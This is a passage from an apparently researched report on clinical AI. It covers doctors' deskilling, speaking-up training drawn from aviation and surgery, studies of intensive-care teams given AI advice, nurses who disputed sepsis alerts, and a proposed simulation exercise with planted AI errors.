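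Experienced doctors can also lose skills. AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?* describes a 2025 study of colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for growths that may become cancer. After doctors began using AI in some examinations, their detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared periods before and after AI was introduced, so changes in patients or workload might explain part of the fall. The AAMC, which represents US medical schools, finds little evidence so far that such losses are widespread.

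Such a loss would matter even in hospitals where the AI is always available. Doctors who no longer spot growths unaided will find it harder to notice those the AI has missed. They would then make more omission errors, although the detection rate with AI might still look good.

Trainees risk never developing the skill. Cottingham (2026) describes three ways this can happen. Students may not learn to reason about patients because the AI supplies the answers, they may not learn when to verify its output, or they may stop monitoring their own thinking and noticing their uncertainty. Failing to learn to reason would also weaken verification and self-monitoring, since someone who can't work through a case has little to check the AI's output against.

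Jesse Burk-Rafel and Robert Wachter call this failure "never-skilling" in a JAMA article of October 2026. The Cypriot news outlet Politis reports in *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αλλάζει την Ιατρική* that they want medical schools to put more emphasis on examining patients in person, because it can reveal information missing from the electronic record. They also want more teaching on how to turn a diagnosis into a treatment plan that suits the patient. To make room, schools would require less memorisation, but students would still have to know physiology and pharmacology and remember what they need in an emergency.

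They propose a new skill, supervisory reasoning, which means evaluating an AI's suggestions independently and deciding whether to accept them, change them or gather more information. Students would practise continually with and without AI, and work through simulated cases with built-in errors. New forms of assessment would separate the trainee's contribution from the algorithm's.

These are proposals, and no trial has tested Burk-Rafel and Wachter's programme as a whole. The experiments in earlier sections give some support to the use of built-in errors. The colonoscopy result offers a plausible reason for practice without AI, but that study did not test whether such practice restores or preserves the skill, or how much doctors would need.

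The clinician-first workflow could provide the practice and the assessment. Each case would produce an unaided answer, the AI's answer and a final decision, so a teacher could see whether the trainee is improving and whether the AI is correcting mistakes or introducing them. A hospital worried about the extra time, or about losing the benefit of seeing the AI's answer early, could require an unaided first answer in a random tenth of cases. This would give it early warning if its doctors' own judgement began to decline.

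## Speaking-up training in cockpits and operating theatres

A rule that a clinician must call a third person when they disagree with an AI works only if the clinician actually calls someone. People at work often notice an error and say nothing. Airlines have trained crews to speak up since the early 1980s, after accidents in which a doubt never got through to the captain, and hospitals later adopted the training. Almost all the evidence on this training concerns human error, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens when a colleague has accepted a machine's wrong output.

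### Why people stay silent

CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals and their staff, often finds in its reviews of surgical claims that a co-worker had a concern but voiced it too weakly or not at all. In claims against CRICO and other major insurers, communication breakdowns were the second most common contributor to surgical errors, after technical performance.

Rank is one reason people stay silent, and even a small difference in standing can be enough. CRICO notes that clinicians hold back from challenging someone who has seen just one similar case. They also defer to each other on matters of specialty, so an anaesthetist may feel unable to comment on a surgical problem.

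Doubt about one's own judgement can also keep people from speaking up. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2016) asked anaesthetists what had held them back in a simulated operation. The five hurdles they mentioned most were uncertainty about the issue, stereotypes of others on the team, respect for experience, expected repercussions, and familiarity with the other person. Familiarity was also among the five things that most often helped, so knowing a colleague well seems to make speaking up easier for some people and harder for others.

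Fear of blame strongly discourages speaking up because the risks come before the benefits. CRICO cites interviews in which employees saw the risks as personal and immediate but were unsure of the benefit. Some assumed a superior would resent a suggestion, although they had never tested this.

People also keep quiet if they expect nothing to change. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a 2014 literature review, treats perceived safety and perceived efficacy as separate influences on speaking up. A hospital can protect staff who raise concerns and still ignore the concerns. *Speaking up as an extension of socio-cultural dynamics in hospital settings*, a 2022 study of seven hospitals, describes organisations that urge staff to report unprofessional behaviour but leave them powerless by failing to act. Nurses in *South Korean Nurses' Experiences of Speaking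 up for Patient Safety* (2023) relied mainly on the official reporting system instead of speaking up directly. Such reports may prevent later errors but usually come too late to help the patient concerned.

Managers who want to reduce these fears often aim for psychological safety, which Amy Edmondson defined in 1999 as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks such as speaking up. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, stress that it belongs to the group and develops from how people treat each other at work. Psychological safety should help with fear and rank, but less with doubt, because a nurse can feel safe and still say nothing if she is not sure that what she saw was a mistake.

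### United 173 and the origins of crew resource management

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, with 189 people aboard when its landing gear malfunctioned. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *United Air Lines, Inc. McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, N8082U* (1979), the aircraft stayed southeast of the airport for about an hour while the crew dealt with the problem and prepared the passengers for an emergency landing. It then ran out of fuel and crashed about six nautical miles from the airport. Eight passengers, the flight engineer and a flight attendant died.

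The NTSB blamed the captain for failing to respond to the low fuel state and to what his crew had told him about it. It found that the other two members of the flight crew had contributed, either by not fully grasping how critical the fuel state was or by not getting their concern across to him. Telling a captain how much fuel is left is different from telling him that the aircraft must land now. Training in assertive speech can help crew members do the latter, but it would do little for those who had not realised how serious the situation was.

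Crew resource management in the United States grew out of a recommendation the NTSB made after this crash. Psych Safety's *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* summarises a 1999 history by Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, which divides the training into generations. The earliest courses included games unrelated to flying, and pilots dismissed the courses as "charm school". After a NASA workshop in 1986, trainers tied the material more closely to aviation and changed "cockpit" to "crew" in the name, though some pilots still complained of "psycho-babble". Later courses included flight attendants, dispatchers and maintenance staff. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm suspect this diluted the original focus on reducing error.

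Airlines then built the training into technical instruction and checklists. This made it routine, but some pilots could no longer explain its purpose beyond helping people work together better. People who take AI courses could likewise forget why they are checking the output if the check becomes a routine item on a form.

### What crews and surgical teams practise

In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010) describe how the US Veterans Health Administration adapted the aviation training for its operating theatres. Surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians learned to challenge each other when they saw a safety risk, to recognise warning signs, and to step back and reassess a situation. The hospitals also had to hold briefings and debriefings.

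In a briefing before the operation, the team works through a checklist covering the patient and what the procedure will need, and the leader invites everyone to speak up about safety concerns. This gives a junior nurse permission in advance, so she does not have to work out during the operation whether the surgeon would mind.

Teams also learn to confirm messages aloud, or "close the loop". An anaesthetist asks for two units of blood, the nurse repeats "two units of blood", and the anaesthetist confirms it. If the nurse misheard, the anaesthetist finds out at once, but the exchange doesn't check whether two units is the right amount.

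For that kind of error, people need a way to disagree. CRICO describes three techniques:

- **CUS** takes its name from three statements that grow firmer: I am concerned, I am uncomfortable, this is a safety issue.
- **DESC** has the speaker describe the situation, express a concern, suggest an alternative and state the consequences.
- **Advocacy plus inquiry** has the speaker give an observation and a concern, then ask for the other person's view.

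In one of CRICO's examples of advocacy plus inquiry, a nurse tells a surgeon that a dropped instrument landed below the surgeon's waist. She says she is worried about contamination and thinks the surgeon should change, then asks what the surgeon thinks. If she asked only "Are you happy with that?", the surgeon would have to guess what she had noticed.

Under aviation's two-challenge rule, a co-pilot who still has a safety concern after challenging the captain twice may take over the controls. A nurse cannot take over an operation, so in the medical version the nurse gets help from a third person. The first challenge can express curiosity and the second concern. CRICO warns that the rule is too slow if someone is about to cut a vital structure or give a drug that will cause a severe allergic reaction. At other critical moments, staff should briefly hold back non-urgent concerns to avoid distracting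 the team.

Direct challenges can also cause trouble when the patient is listening. Taylor, Columbus and Banner (2024), in *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, simulated an obstetric case in which clinicians made poor decisions and treated each other disrespectfully. Open challenges disrupted the team and threatened the patient's trust, so the researchers see a place for less assertive ways of raising a concern. Some units described by CRICO use a code word. When a team member asks for a "clarification" or an "update", the staff step out of earshot to talk.

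After an operation, the team holds a debriefing to discuss what went well and what to change. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe a study of anaesthesia teams debriefing after a simulated emergency. Psychological safety was lower when leaders made negative judgements, and also when they combined advocacy with inquiry in the first ten minutes. This combination helps a junior challenge a senior, but it may feel like an assessment when the senior uses it on the team.

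### What the reviews found at each level

*Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) sorted 58 published accounts of aviation training by the Kirkpatrick scale. Trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and behaved more as the trainers wanted, but it was unclear whether flying had become safer. An update, *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), added 28 accounts from aviation, medicine, offshore oil, shipping and nuclear power. Reactions were still positive, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed, and the effect on safety was still unknown.

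O'Connor, Jones and McCauley (2012) evaluated the training in US naval aviation. They used 172 responses to a knowledge test, a survey of 553 aviators' attitudes, and mishap rates from 1997 to 2007. The aviators thought the training was useful, knew its content reasonably well and agreed with its ideas, but the researchers found no evidence that it affected the mishap rate.

| Evidence | Reactions | Learning | Behaviour | Results |
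|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salas and colleagues, aviation | Positive | Improved | Improved | Unknown |
| 2006 update, five industries | Positive | Mixed | Mixed | Unknown |
| O'Connor and colleagues, naval aviation | Positive | Good knowledge and attitudes | Not reported | No evidence of fewer mishaps |
| O'Dea and colleagues, acute hospital care | Not pooled here | Large effect on knowledge, small on attitudes | Large effect | Not established |
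| Neily and colleagues, veterans' hospitals | Not the focus | Not the focus | Hospitals reported their own use of briefings | Fewer deaths, without random assignment |

Accidents are too rare to show easily whether training works. Suppose a navy has four mishaps a year involving poor teamwork, and training halves that number. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, researchers would need about 45 mishaps from before the training and 23 from after it, which would take more than eleven years of records for each period. Aircraft and pilots change a good deal in that time. The lack of evidence on safety is therefore only a weak reason to think the training fails, and it doesn't show that the training works.

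Hospitals have more bad outcomes to count than aviation does. *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) pooled 20 studies from acute care. It found large effects on knowledge and behaviour, but the evidence did not establish a benefit to patients or show that the effects last.

### Surgical deaths in veterans' hospitals

The veterans' programme provides the most encouraging evidence on patients. Each hospital prepared for two months, then closed its operating theatres for a day so that whole teams could train together. Trainers interviewed and coached staff by telephone four times over the following year.

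Neily and colleagues compared 74 hospitals that received the programme with 34 that had not yet received it, using 182,409 sampled procedures. Deaths from any cause within 30 days of surgery fell by 18% in the trained hospitals (95% CI 9% to 24%) and by 7% in the others (95% CI from a 20% fall to a 6% rise). Risk-adjusted deaths per 1,000 procedures fell from 17 to 14 in the trained hospitals and from 15 to 14 in the others.

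The two groups therefore ended at the same level. The trained hospitals started with more deaths, and hospitals with an unusually bad year often improve the next year anyway. Chance could also explain the gap between the two percentage falls. To account for the different starting points, the researchers grouped hospitals by how likely they were to be in the trained group, given their size, location, complexity and earlier rates of death and complications. Comparing similar hospitals, they estimated that the fall was about one and a half times as large in the trained hospitals (rate ratio 1.49, 95% CI 1.10 to 2.07).

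Hospitals had 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 procedures for each extra quarter they had been in the programme, as one would expect if the training worked. However, the health service had asked its regional directors to rank training dates by how ready their hospitals were, so some hospitals may have started early because they were already better prepared to improve. *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills, 2011), a later analysis of the same programme, also found fewer surgical complications.

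Even if the programme saved lives, speaking up may not have been the main reason. Staff told the researchers that briefings revealed a patient on blood thinners, a patient who needed a heart check before surgery, and missing equipment. The briefing prompted people to mention these things, so nobody had to interrupt a surgeon. In an earlier study, deaths also fell across eight hospitals that introduced a surgical checklist. Only 35 of the 74 trained hospitals reported better communication among theatre staff. This suggests giving people who work with AI a set time to state their doubts about its output, as well as teaching them to raise doubts unprompted.

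### Two studies of the same technique

Pian-Smith and colleagues taught the two-challenge rule to anaesthesia residents in 2009 and compared their behaviour in simulated cases before and after. O'Donovan and McAuliffe report that the residents challenged others more effectively afterwards. The researchers had expected higher scores, however, because they had told the residents they would get chances to practise speaking up. Some of the gain may also have come from meeting a similar situation for the second time.

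Raemer and colleagues ran a randomised trial with fully trained anaesthetists on a compulsory crisis-management course in Boston. Each took part in a simulated operation with three events that called for speaking up, one caused by a surgeon, one by a circulating nurse (who works outside the sterile area) and one by another anaesthetist. Thirty-five had a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before the simulation, and 36 had it afterwards. The workshop made no statistically significant difference to how they responded to any of the events.

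The participants' experience is a better explanation than poor teaching, which is unlikely because Raemer and Minehart worked on both studies. Residents are still learning how to behave in an operating theatre, while a practising anaesthetist has years of habit to overcome in 50 minutes. The designs also differ, since only Raemer's trial had a control group to account for what people learn just by doing the exercise.

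The trial was also small. According to O'Donovan and McAuliffe, only 25% of its participants spoke up to the other anaesthetist. With about 35 people in each group, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a rise from 25% to nearly 60%, but would often miss a rise to 40%, which a hospital would still welcome. The trial is good evidence that a short workshop does not make experienced staff much more likely to speak up, but weaker evidence that it has no effect.

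In both studies, participants were less likely to speak up to the circulating nurse. O'Donovan and McAuliffe think the participants may not have appreciated the nurse's role. Rank cannot explain the difference, because anaesthetists have nothing to fear from a nurse's seniority. Courses that present silence only as a junior's fear of a senior would therefore leave out this kind of silence.

### Why other results differ

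O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed 14 hospital programmes and found mixed results, partly because researchers measured different things. In one course, interns watched videos of senior doctors describing times they had struggled to be assertive as interns. Afterwards, the interns had more positive attitudes towards speaking up to seniors but did no better in exercises with actors playing patients, so measuring attitudes alone would have made the course look successful.

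Workplace records are hard to interpret. Reports of concerns rose over three years after one programme on professional behaviour, and the number of near misses and serious events that needed investigation fell after another. The reviewers treat both changes as good signs, but more reports could mean worse behaviour, and fewer recorded near misses could mean that staff had stopped mentioning them. Simulation avoids this problem because researchers know exactly how many errors they planted. Participants, however, know that no patient is at risk and that they won't have to work with an offended surgeon the next day.

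Leaders' behaviour can strengthen or undo what a course teaches. In one programme, nurses watched videos in which their own senior staff told them to speak up, then discussed the barriers and wrote action plans. Their scores for speaking up rose, while those of a control group did not. In *Incivility in Operating Rooms Associated with Diminished Clinical Performance*, Cheney describes a randomised simulation in which anaesthesia residents had to manage a hidden haemorrhage. Those who worked with an actor playing an impatient surgeon performed worse than those who did not. A surgeon's rudeness may therefore harm a team's performance a good deal, even if everyone has learned what to say when speaking up.

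Helmreich and his co-authors found that pilots' acceptance of the training's basic ideas tended to slip in the years after their first course. Armour and colleagues found that improvements seen after surgical team training disappeared within months. The veterans' hospitals had a year of coaching, which may be one reason their results look better than those of a single workshop.

Recent research has not settled how much training is enough. *Systematically analyzing behavior change techniques used in 44 interventions*, a review from October 2025, covers programmes to reduce unprofessional behaviour among healthcare staff. Some taught speaking up through rehearsed responses or assertiveness training. These ranged from a single 45-minute session to ten daily sessions, and some had only 14 or 20 participants. They dealt with rudeness and similar behaviour, which staff may recognise more confidently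 than a subtle clinical mistake.

### When the error comes from a machine

A nurse who doubts an AI's output usually has to challenge a colleague who has accepted it. The colleague may not be able to defend the recommendation because they never worked through the case without the AI. It is better to ask the colleague what evidence there is apart from the AI's score than to ask "What do you think?" That question is useful when someone has formed a judgement, but here the colleague can answer it by reading out the score.

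The nurse may also find it harder to overcome her own doubt, because she may know that the system is usually right and often cannot see how it produced its answer. She then has to disagree with both the physician and the system's output. But questioning a sensor reading is less personal than questioning a doctor's competence, so she may find it easier to raise the concern. No study covered here measured which effect is stronger.

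In an invented example, a man with heart failure is recovering from a hip operation. The hospital's software alerts staff to a high risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because it recorded a pulse of 128 and rapid breathing while he was climbing stairs with a physiotherapist. The physician accepts the alert and orders two litres of intravenous fluid, which could overload the patient's heart.

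"The alert used a pulse of 128 from when he was on the stairs," the nurse says. "I've just taken it at rest and it's 82. I'm concerned that two litres could put him into heart failure. What else makes you think it's sepsis?"

"The system has him as high risk, and it usually picks these up before we do," the physician replies. "Let's get the fluid in."

"I'm uncomfortable starting it based on that score. His breathing, temperature and blood pressure are normal now. This is a safety issue. Can you examine him before I give it?"

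The physician comes to the bedside, examines the man and orders blood tests before deciding on the fluid. If the physician had refused, the nurse would have told them she was calling the senior doctor on duty, and would have stayed with the patient until help came.

The first challenge contains an observation, a concern and a question. The second uses the firmer wording of CUS and asks for a specific action. The nurse says that the reading behind the alert is misleading, which she can show, but leaves open whether the patient has sepsis. Normal readings at rest don't rule out an infection, and a delay in treating sepsis can be fatal, so the hospital would need a strict time limit for the senior doctor's response.

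How the physician responds matters as much as what the nurse says. Suppose the system raises 100 alerts, 90 of them right, and the nurse questions six of the ten wrong alerts and nine of the right ones. If the physician re-examines the patient each time and judges correctly, the team corrects six errors and does nine unnecessary checks. If the physician accepts the nurse's objection without checking each time, the team corrects six errors but makes nine new ones. Senior staff therefore need to practise checking the evidence when challenged, without dismissing the nurse or deferring to her.

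If the software raises no alert while a patient deteriorates, the nurse has no recommendation to dispute, and her colleagues may not realise that they are relying on the software. She can still start with what she has seen: "The system hasn't flagged him, but he's confused and he wasn't this morning." A briefing can help by giving the team a set time to ask which patients worry someone despite a reassuring score.

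Staff also need to report the error after dealing with the patient. The sepsis software will keep treating exercise as illness until someone changes it, whereas a colleague who has misread a chart may learn from the conversation. The formal reporting that the Korean nurses preferred is useful here if the report reaches people who can correct the system and the nurse hears what they did about it.

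These techniques have worked with human error, but that does not prove that they work with machine error. In 2012, O'Connor and colleagues called for crew resource management to adapt to highly automated aircraft, and in Skitka's flight simulation, adding a second crew member without such training did not reduce automation bias. A hospital could test the techniques by repeating Raemer's experiment with a planted AI error. Half of the teams would face a physician who has accepted a wrong alert, and half would face a physician who has made the same mistake unaided. Within each half, the hospital would randomly choose which teams train first. It would also include cases in which the alert or the physician is right, to count needless challenges.

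## Intensive-care teams given AI advice

Two studies in simulated intensive-care units come close to the experiment just proposed. Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, filmed whole teams and recorded what people said after consulting an automatic ventilator. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, gave individual physicians treatment advice that was sometimes dangerous. Neither group of researchers, nor any other discussed so far, taught anyone to speak up about an AI's error and then measured whether they did. Someone may have run such a trial in 2025 or 2026.

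### Knowing who knows what

Intensive-care staff know different things about a patient. One nurse knows how he coped with being turned overnight, another knows what his family said about his medicines, and the physician knows what the surgeon planned. Psychologists use the term "transactive memory" for a team's shared knowledge of who knows what. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* also uses it to cover knowing who is responsible for each piece of information.

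A team with good transactive memory can find a fact quickly without everyone having to remember it. But groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, as Bienefeld and colleagues point out. A fact that only one person knows may therefore never reach whoever is deciding on treatment.

Staff also have to know which facts a machine has, how to find them and what it lacks. A program that reads only the electronic record cannot allow for something a nurse can see on the patient's chest. *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* also warns that people may rely on AI so heavily that they stop building up their own memory and the team's.

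### What followed a look at the ventilator

Bienefeld's 180 participants were physicians and nurses at a large Swiss teaching hospital, who took part during their yearly simulation training. The researchers randomly assigned them to 45 teams of four people who had not worked in the same team before. Each team treated one simulated patient with either a heart attack, septic shock, or a collapsed lung after multiple injuries.

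The AI was a ventilator that adjusts itself to the patient's breathing, a job that physicians and nurses used to do. Everyone had worked with it for at least six months. They consulted it by opening tabs on its screen and looking for patterns in the data, and they often changed a setting as they did so.

A coder who did not know the hypotheses watched the recordings and marked every time someone did one of five things:

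- asked a colleague for information
- looked for information on the ventilator
- read another device, such as a heart monitor
- put forward an idea about the diagnosis
- spoke up, which meant voicing doubt about what a teammate was saying or doing

In one example of speaking up, a team member rejects a colleague's diagnosis because the ventilator shows breaths that are far too small and the right lung does not sound clear.

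Two senior physicians scored each team on how quickly and correctly it diagnosed and treated the patient. The researchers split the teams at the median score and calculated how often one kind of event came directly after another. In the table below, a positive number means this happened more often than expected by chance, and a negative number means it happened less often. Values above 1.96 or below -1.96 are statistically significant by the usual standard.

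| Sequence of events | 22 higher-performing teams | 23 lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the ventilator, then suggested a diagnosis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulted the ventilator, then spoke up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asked a colleague, then suggested a diagnosis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Asked a colleague, then spoke up | −2.06 | −1.92 |

The higher-performing teams did not differ significantly from the others in how often they consulted the ventilator or spoke up. In 20 minutes, they consulted it about 16 times and spoke up about six times, compared with 19 and five in the other group. But only in the higher-performing teams were the two actions linked, with one tending to come straight after the other. This fits the conclusion of *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on teams that include AI, that results depend on how the team interacts as well as on what the AI can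 do.

Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to voice a doubt when they can point to a machine's data, because they are then less afraid of blame or losing face. They also warn that staff who get used to hiding behind the technology may keep quiet about equally valid doubts that no machine supports.

The study cannot show that using the ventilator led anyone to speak up, because the researchers only observed how teams used it. A nurse who already doubts a diagnosis may check the ventilator for evidence before objecting. Skilled staff may also be better at reading the ventilator, more willing to object and better at treating the patient, without any of these causing the others.

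The type of patient could also matter, since a ventilator provides more information about a collapsed lung than about a heart attack. The published analysis pools all three scenarios, so if teams tended to score higher with the lung patient, the scenario could explain the pattern. The analysis also pools 9,850 events from only 45 teams, so a few talkative teams could account for much of a high value.

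The biggest limitation for training is that the researchers don't describe planting any error in the ventilator. People who spoke up were contradicting a teammate, often with the ventilator's help. If the ventilator had been wrong, speaking up in the same way could have spread its error through the team.

### Physicians offered dangerous doses

Festor and colleagues did plant errors. At Imperial College London, 38 intensive-care physicians each saw six simulated patients with sepsis. For each patient, they could examine a mannequin, read the chart and the monitor, and question a nurse, played by a member of the research team. They then prescribed hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. After seeing an AI's recommended doses on a screen, they prescribed again. Finally, they said whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give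 the AI's doses automatically.

The researchers had written the six recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and the first was always one of these. The other two were unsafe because they involved extreme over- or underdosing. One of the unsafe recommendations was to steeply increase the vasopressor for a patient who had infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. The physicians were told that the AI had done well on past data but that nobody had yet evaluated it prospectively.

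The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% rejection rate for unsafe advice in the paper's summary also counts cases in which physicians asked for a senior or second opinion without stopping the dose. A senior colleague would probably have caught the error in most of these cases but not all, since senior physicians in the experiment stopped 83% of the unsafe doses.

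Unlike the car buyers, these physicians did better than if they had accepted all the AI's advice. They were right about whether to stop a recommendation in 75% of cases, while accepting everything would have been right in two-thirds of cases, the share that were safe. But by the formula in the first section, if more than about 74% of an AI's recommendations were safe, physicians who stopped advice at these rates would make more mistakes than if they accepted everything.

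The formula weights both kinds of error equally, but a physician who stops a safe dose will usually replace it with a reasonable one, whereas an unsafe dose could kill the patient.

The physicians may have done well because they chose a dose before seeing the AI's, as in the clinician-first workflow. The unsafe doses may also have been easier to spot because they were extreme, whereas the Lahore researchers described their planted errors as subtle. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it had no group that saw the advice first and no advice that was only slightly wrong.

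Physicians who rejected the AI's dose could still be influenced by it. After seeing the recommendation, physicians changed their prescription in 46% of cases. The researchers measured the AI's influence as the fraction of the gap between the physician's first dose and the AI's dose that the second dose closed. For example, a physician who goes from 100 to 150 millilitres an hour after the AI recommends 300 has moved a quarter of the way. On this measure, the influence of safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly.

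Unsafe recommendations were often further from what physicians would normally prescribe, so the same relative influence could produce a larger change in dose. Vasopressor doses shifted on average by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. An instructor who recorded only whether trainees stopped the AI's dose would miss this effect.

### Explanations and a nurse who argued back

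Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the physicians looked. These physicians looked at the AI's screen about 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but they did not look back more often at the patient, the chart or the monitor. This is less worrying than the skipped checks in Berlin, because the physicians had just examined all three. Still, there was little sign that they went back to find out why the AI might be wrong.

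The screen also showed four explanations for each recommendation:

- how much better the AI expected its choice to be than the alternatives
- how it expected the dose to change the patient's short-term risk of death
- which five pieces of patient data had mattered most
- which three examples from its training had influenced it most

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed how the same 19 physicians used these explanations. Their gaze settled on an explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but the sample was too small to tell whether this difference was real. The physicians rated explanations in general at 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their rating of each type was unrelated to how much they had looked at it. Course evaluators should therefore be cautious about trainees' answers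 when asking whether explanations helped. Every physician saw all four explanations, so neither paper can show whether explanations changed any decisions.

Unsafe advice made physicians more likely to want a senior or second opinion. They wanted one in 40% of cases before seeing the AI's recommendation and in 57% after seeing an unsafe one. Junior physicians asked for help more often than seniors (70% compared with 28%), which suggests that juniors using an AI tool need a senior available to consult.

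In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's decision. Only two of the 38 physicians changed their minds, both juniors who had stopped an unsafe dose and now let it through. With so few physicians in the study, the true share of physicians who would change their minds could be from below 1% to about 18%.

No physician changed in the other direction, from accepting an unsafe dose to rejecting it. About six would have accepted one before the nurse challenged them, assuming they did so at the overall rate. This may not be strong evidence against speaking up, because the script dealt with the technology's benefits and limits and with legal questions. A nurse who reports a new finding about the patient, as the techniques in the previous section require, might be more persuasive.

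Festor and colleagues think a short briefing on the points in the script could have protected the two juniors. They did not test this, and the warnings in Berlin and at BCG are reasons to doubt it.

### Nurses who objected to an alert

The London physicians had authority over the dose, were under no time pressure and did not risk their jobs. Press accounts of nurses who disagreed with their hospitals' alerts describe much harder conditions.

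Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a dispute involving Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. Hart's supervising charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were not working properly, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused.

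A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) reports instead that the physician's intervention led to a slow infusion of fluid. In both accounts, Hart's supervisor insisted on the protocol and a physician who happened to be nearby settled the dispute.

Hart knew about the catheter but had no authority to change the treatment, and the charge nurse, who was senior to Hart, was following the alert. The person who could resolve this learned of it by chance. A team with good transactive memory would know that the bedside nurse may have seen something the software cannot take into account, and would ask the nurse before giving the fluid.

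Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, followed a sepsis alert she was sure was wrong. She thought the algorithm had not allowed for her patient's leukaemia, according to *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an exception, and she said she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and increase his costs.

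Under such a rule, even a confident nurse has a reason to comply. If she is 80% sure that an alert is wrong and overrides it, there is a one-in-five chance that she will be the person who ignored a real case of sepsis. If she follows a false alert, the patient bears most of the harm. Training may help her express her doubt, but the hospital's rules still determine what she risks by doing so.

Time pressure makes objecting even harder, because arguing over a sepsis alert can delay urgent treatment. False alarms also use up time staff need for checking. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Staff must assess each one, which takes them away from patients already at high risk. In the London simulation, by contrast, physicians dealt with one patient at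 a time.

Nurses can also raise doubts collectively. Beebe, a union representative, asked for a formal discussion before UC Davis tried a chest sensor that tracked patients' vital signs. She felt that managers had few clear answers and that they saw the nurses as resistant to technology. The hospital ran the sensor alongside its existing monitors, found no clear advantage and decided not to adopt it. A trial like this gives staff and managers evidence to discuss.

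National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, is campaigning to protect nurses from discipline if they disregard automated advice, Euronews reports. In a survey of the union's members, many disagreed with AI-generated risk assessments and handover notes (Mills Rodrigo, *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, 2026). Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital have won AI guardrails in their contract (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars*, 2026).

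None of this shows how often nurses are right, because a nurse who stopped a dangerous treatment is more likely to appear in the news than one who ignored a real case of sepsis. The St. Rose hospital would not discuss Hart's case but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it. That may well be the hospital's policy, but a charge nurse still treated the alert as an order.

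### A simulation exercise with a planted AI error

A hospital could build a team exercise around a case like Hart's. Repeating that one case would mostly teach people to distrust sepsis alerts, so the exercise should include several patients, and the team should not be told when the AI is wrong.

| Patient | What the AI does | What is true | What a good team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a dialysis catheter under the gown | Flags sepsis, which triggers a large dose of fluid | The standard dose could be dangerous | Holds the dose and gets an immediate decision from a physician |
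| Looks similar but has healthy kidneys | Raises the same alert | The alert and the protocol are right | Gives the fluid without delay |
| Has become confused since the morning | Raises no alert | Sepsis is developing | Acts on what the nurse has noticed |
| Seems to be recovering | Flags sepsis | The alert is right, but the physician dismisses it | Uses the data behind the alert to challenge the physician |

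The first and third patients test for commission and omission errors. Both are necessary because the Berlin students became more careful only about the kind of failure they had experienced. The second patient tests for under-reliance. In the fourth case, someone uses a machine's information to correct a colleague, which resembles what Bienefeld and colleagues observed. The hospital would also add routine patients so that most of the alerts are right.

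The exercise needs the pressures that the London experiment left out. A nurse and a physician would play their own roles while an instructor plays the charge nurse. Only the bedside nurse would be able to see the catheter, and the physician would be busy with another patient but reachable by phone. The patient would get worse over time. The hospital's real protocol and rule for overriding an alert would apply. If teams cannot reach a physician in time under that rule, the hospital needs to change the rule, however well the staff communicate.

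The instructor playing the charge nurse needs a script so that every team meets the same resistance. For example, the instructor could insist on the protocol once, then agree to call the physician if the nurse mentions both the catheter and the danger to the lungs. Specialists should decide beforehand which treatments count as acceptable, because the physician's order differs between the two accounts of Hart's case and either treatment might be defensible. Festor and colleagues had specialists try out their scenarios before the experiment.

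Observers should record each step between noticing a problem and changing the treatment, because a team can fail at any of them. Suppose 20 teams treat the dialysis patient. In 16 teams, the nurse notices the catheter, and in 14 of those the nurse tells a colleague why it matters. The colleague checks in eight of those 14 teams, and seven of those eight withhold the fluid.

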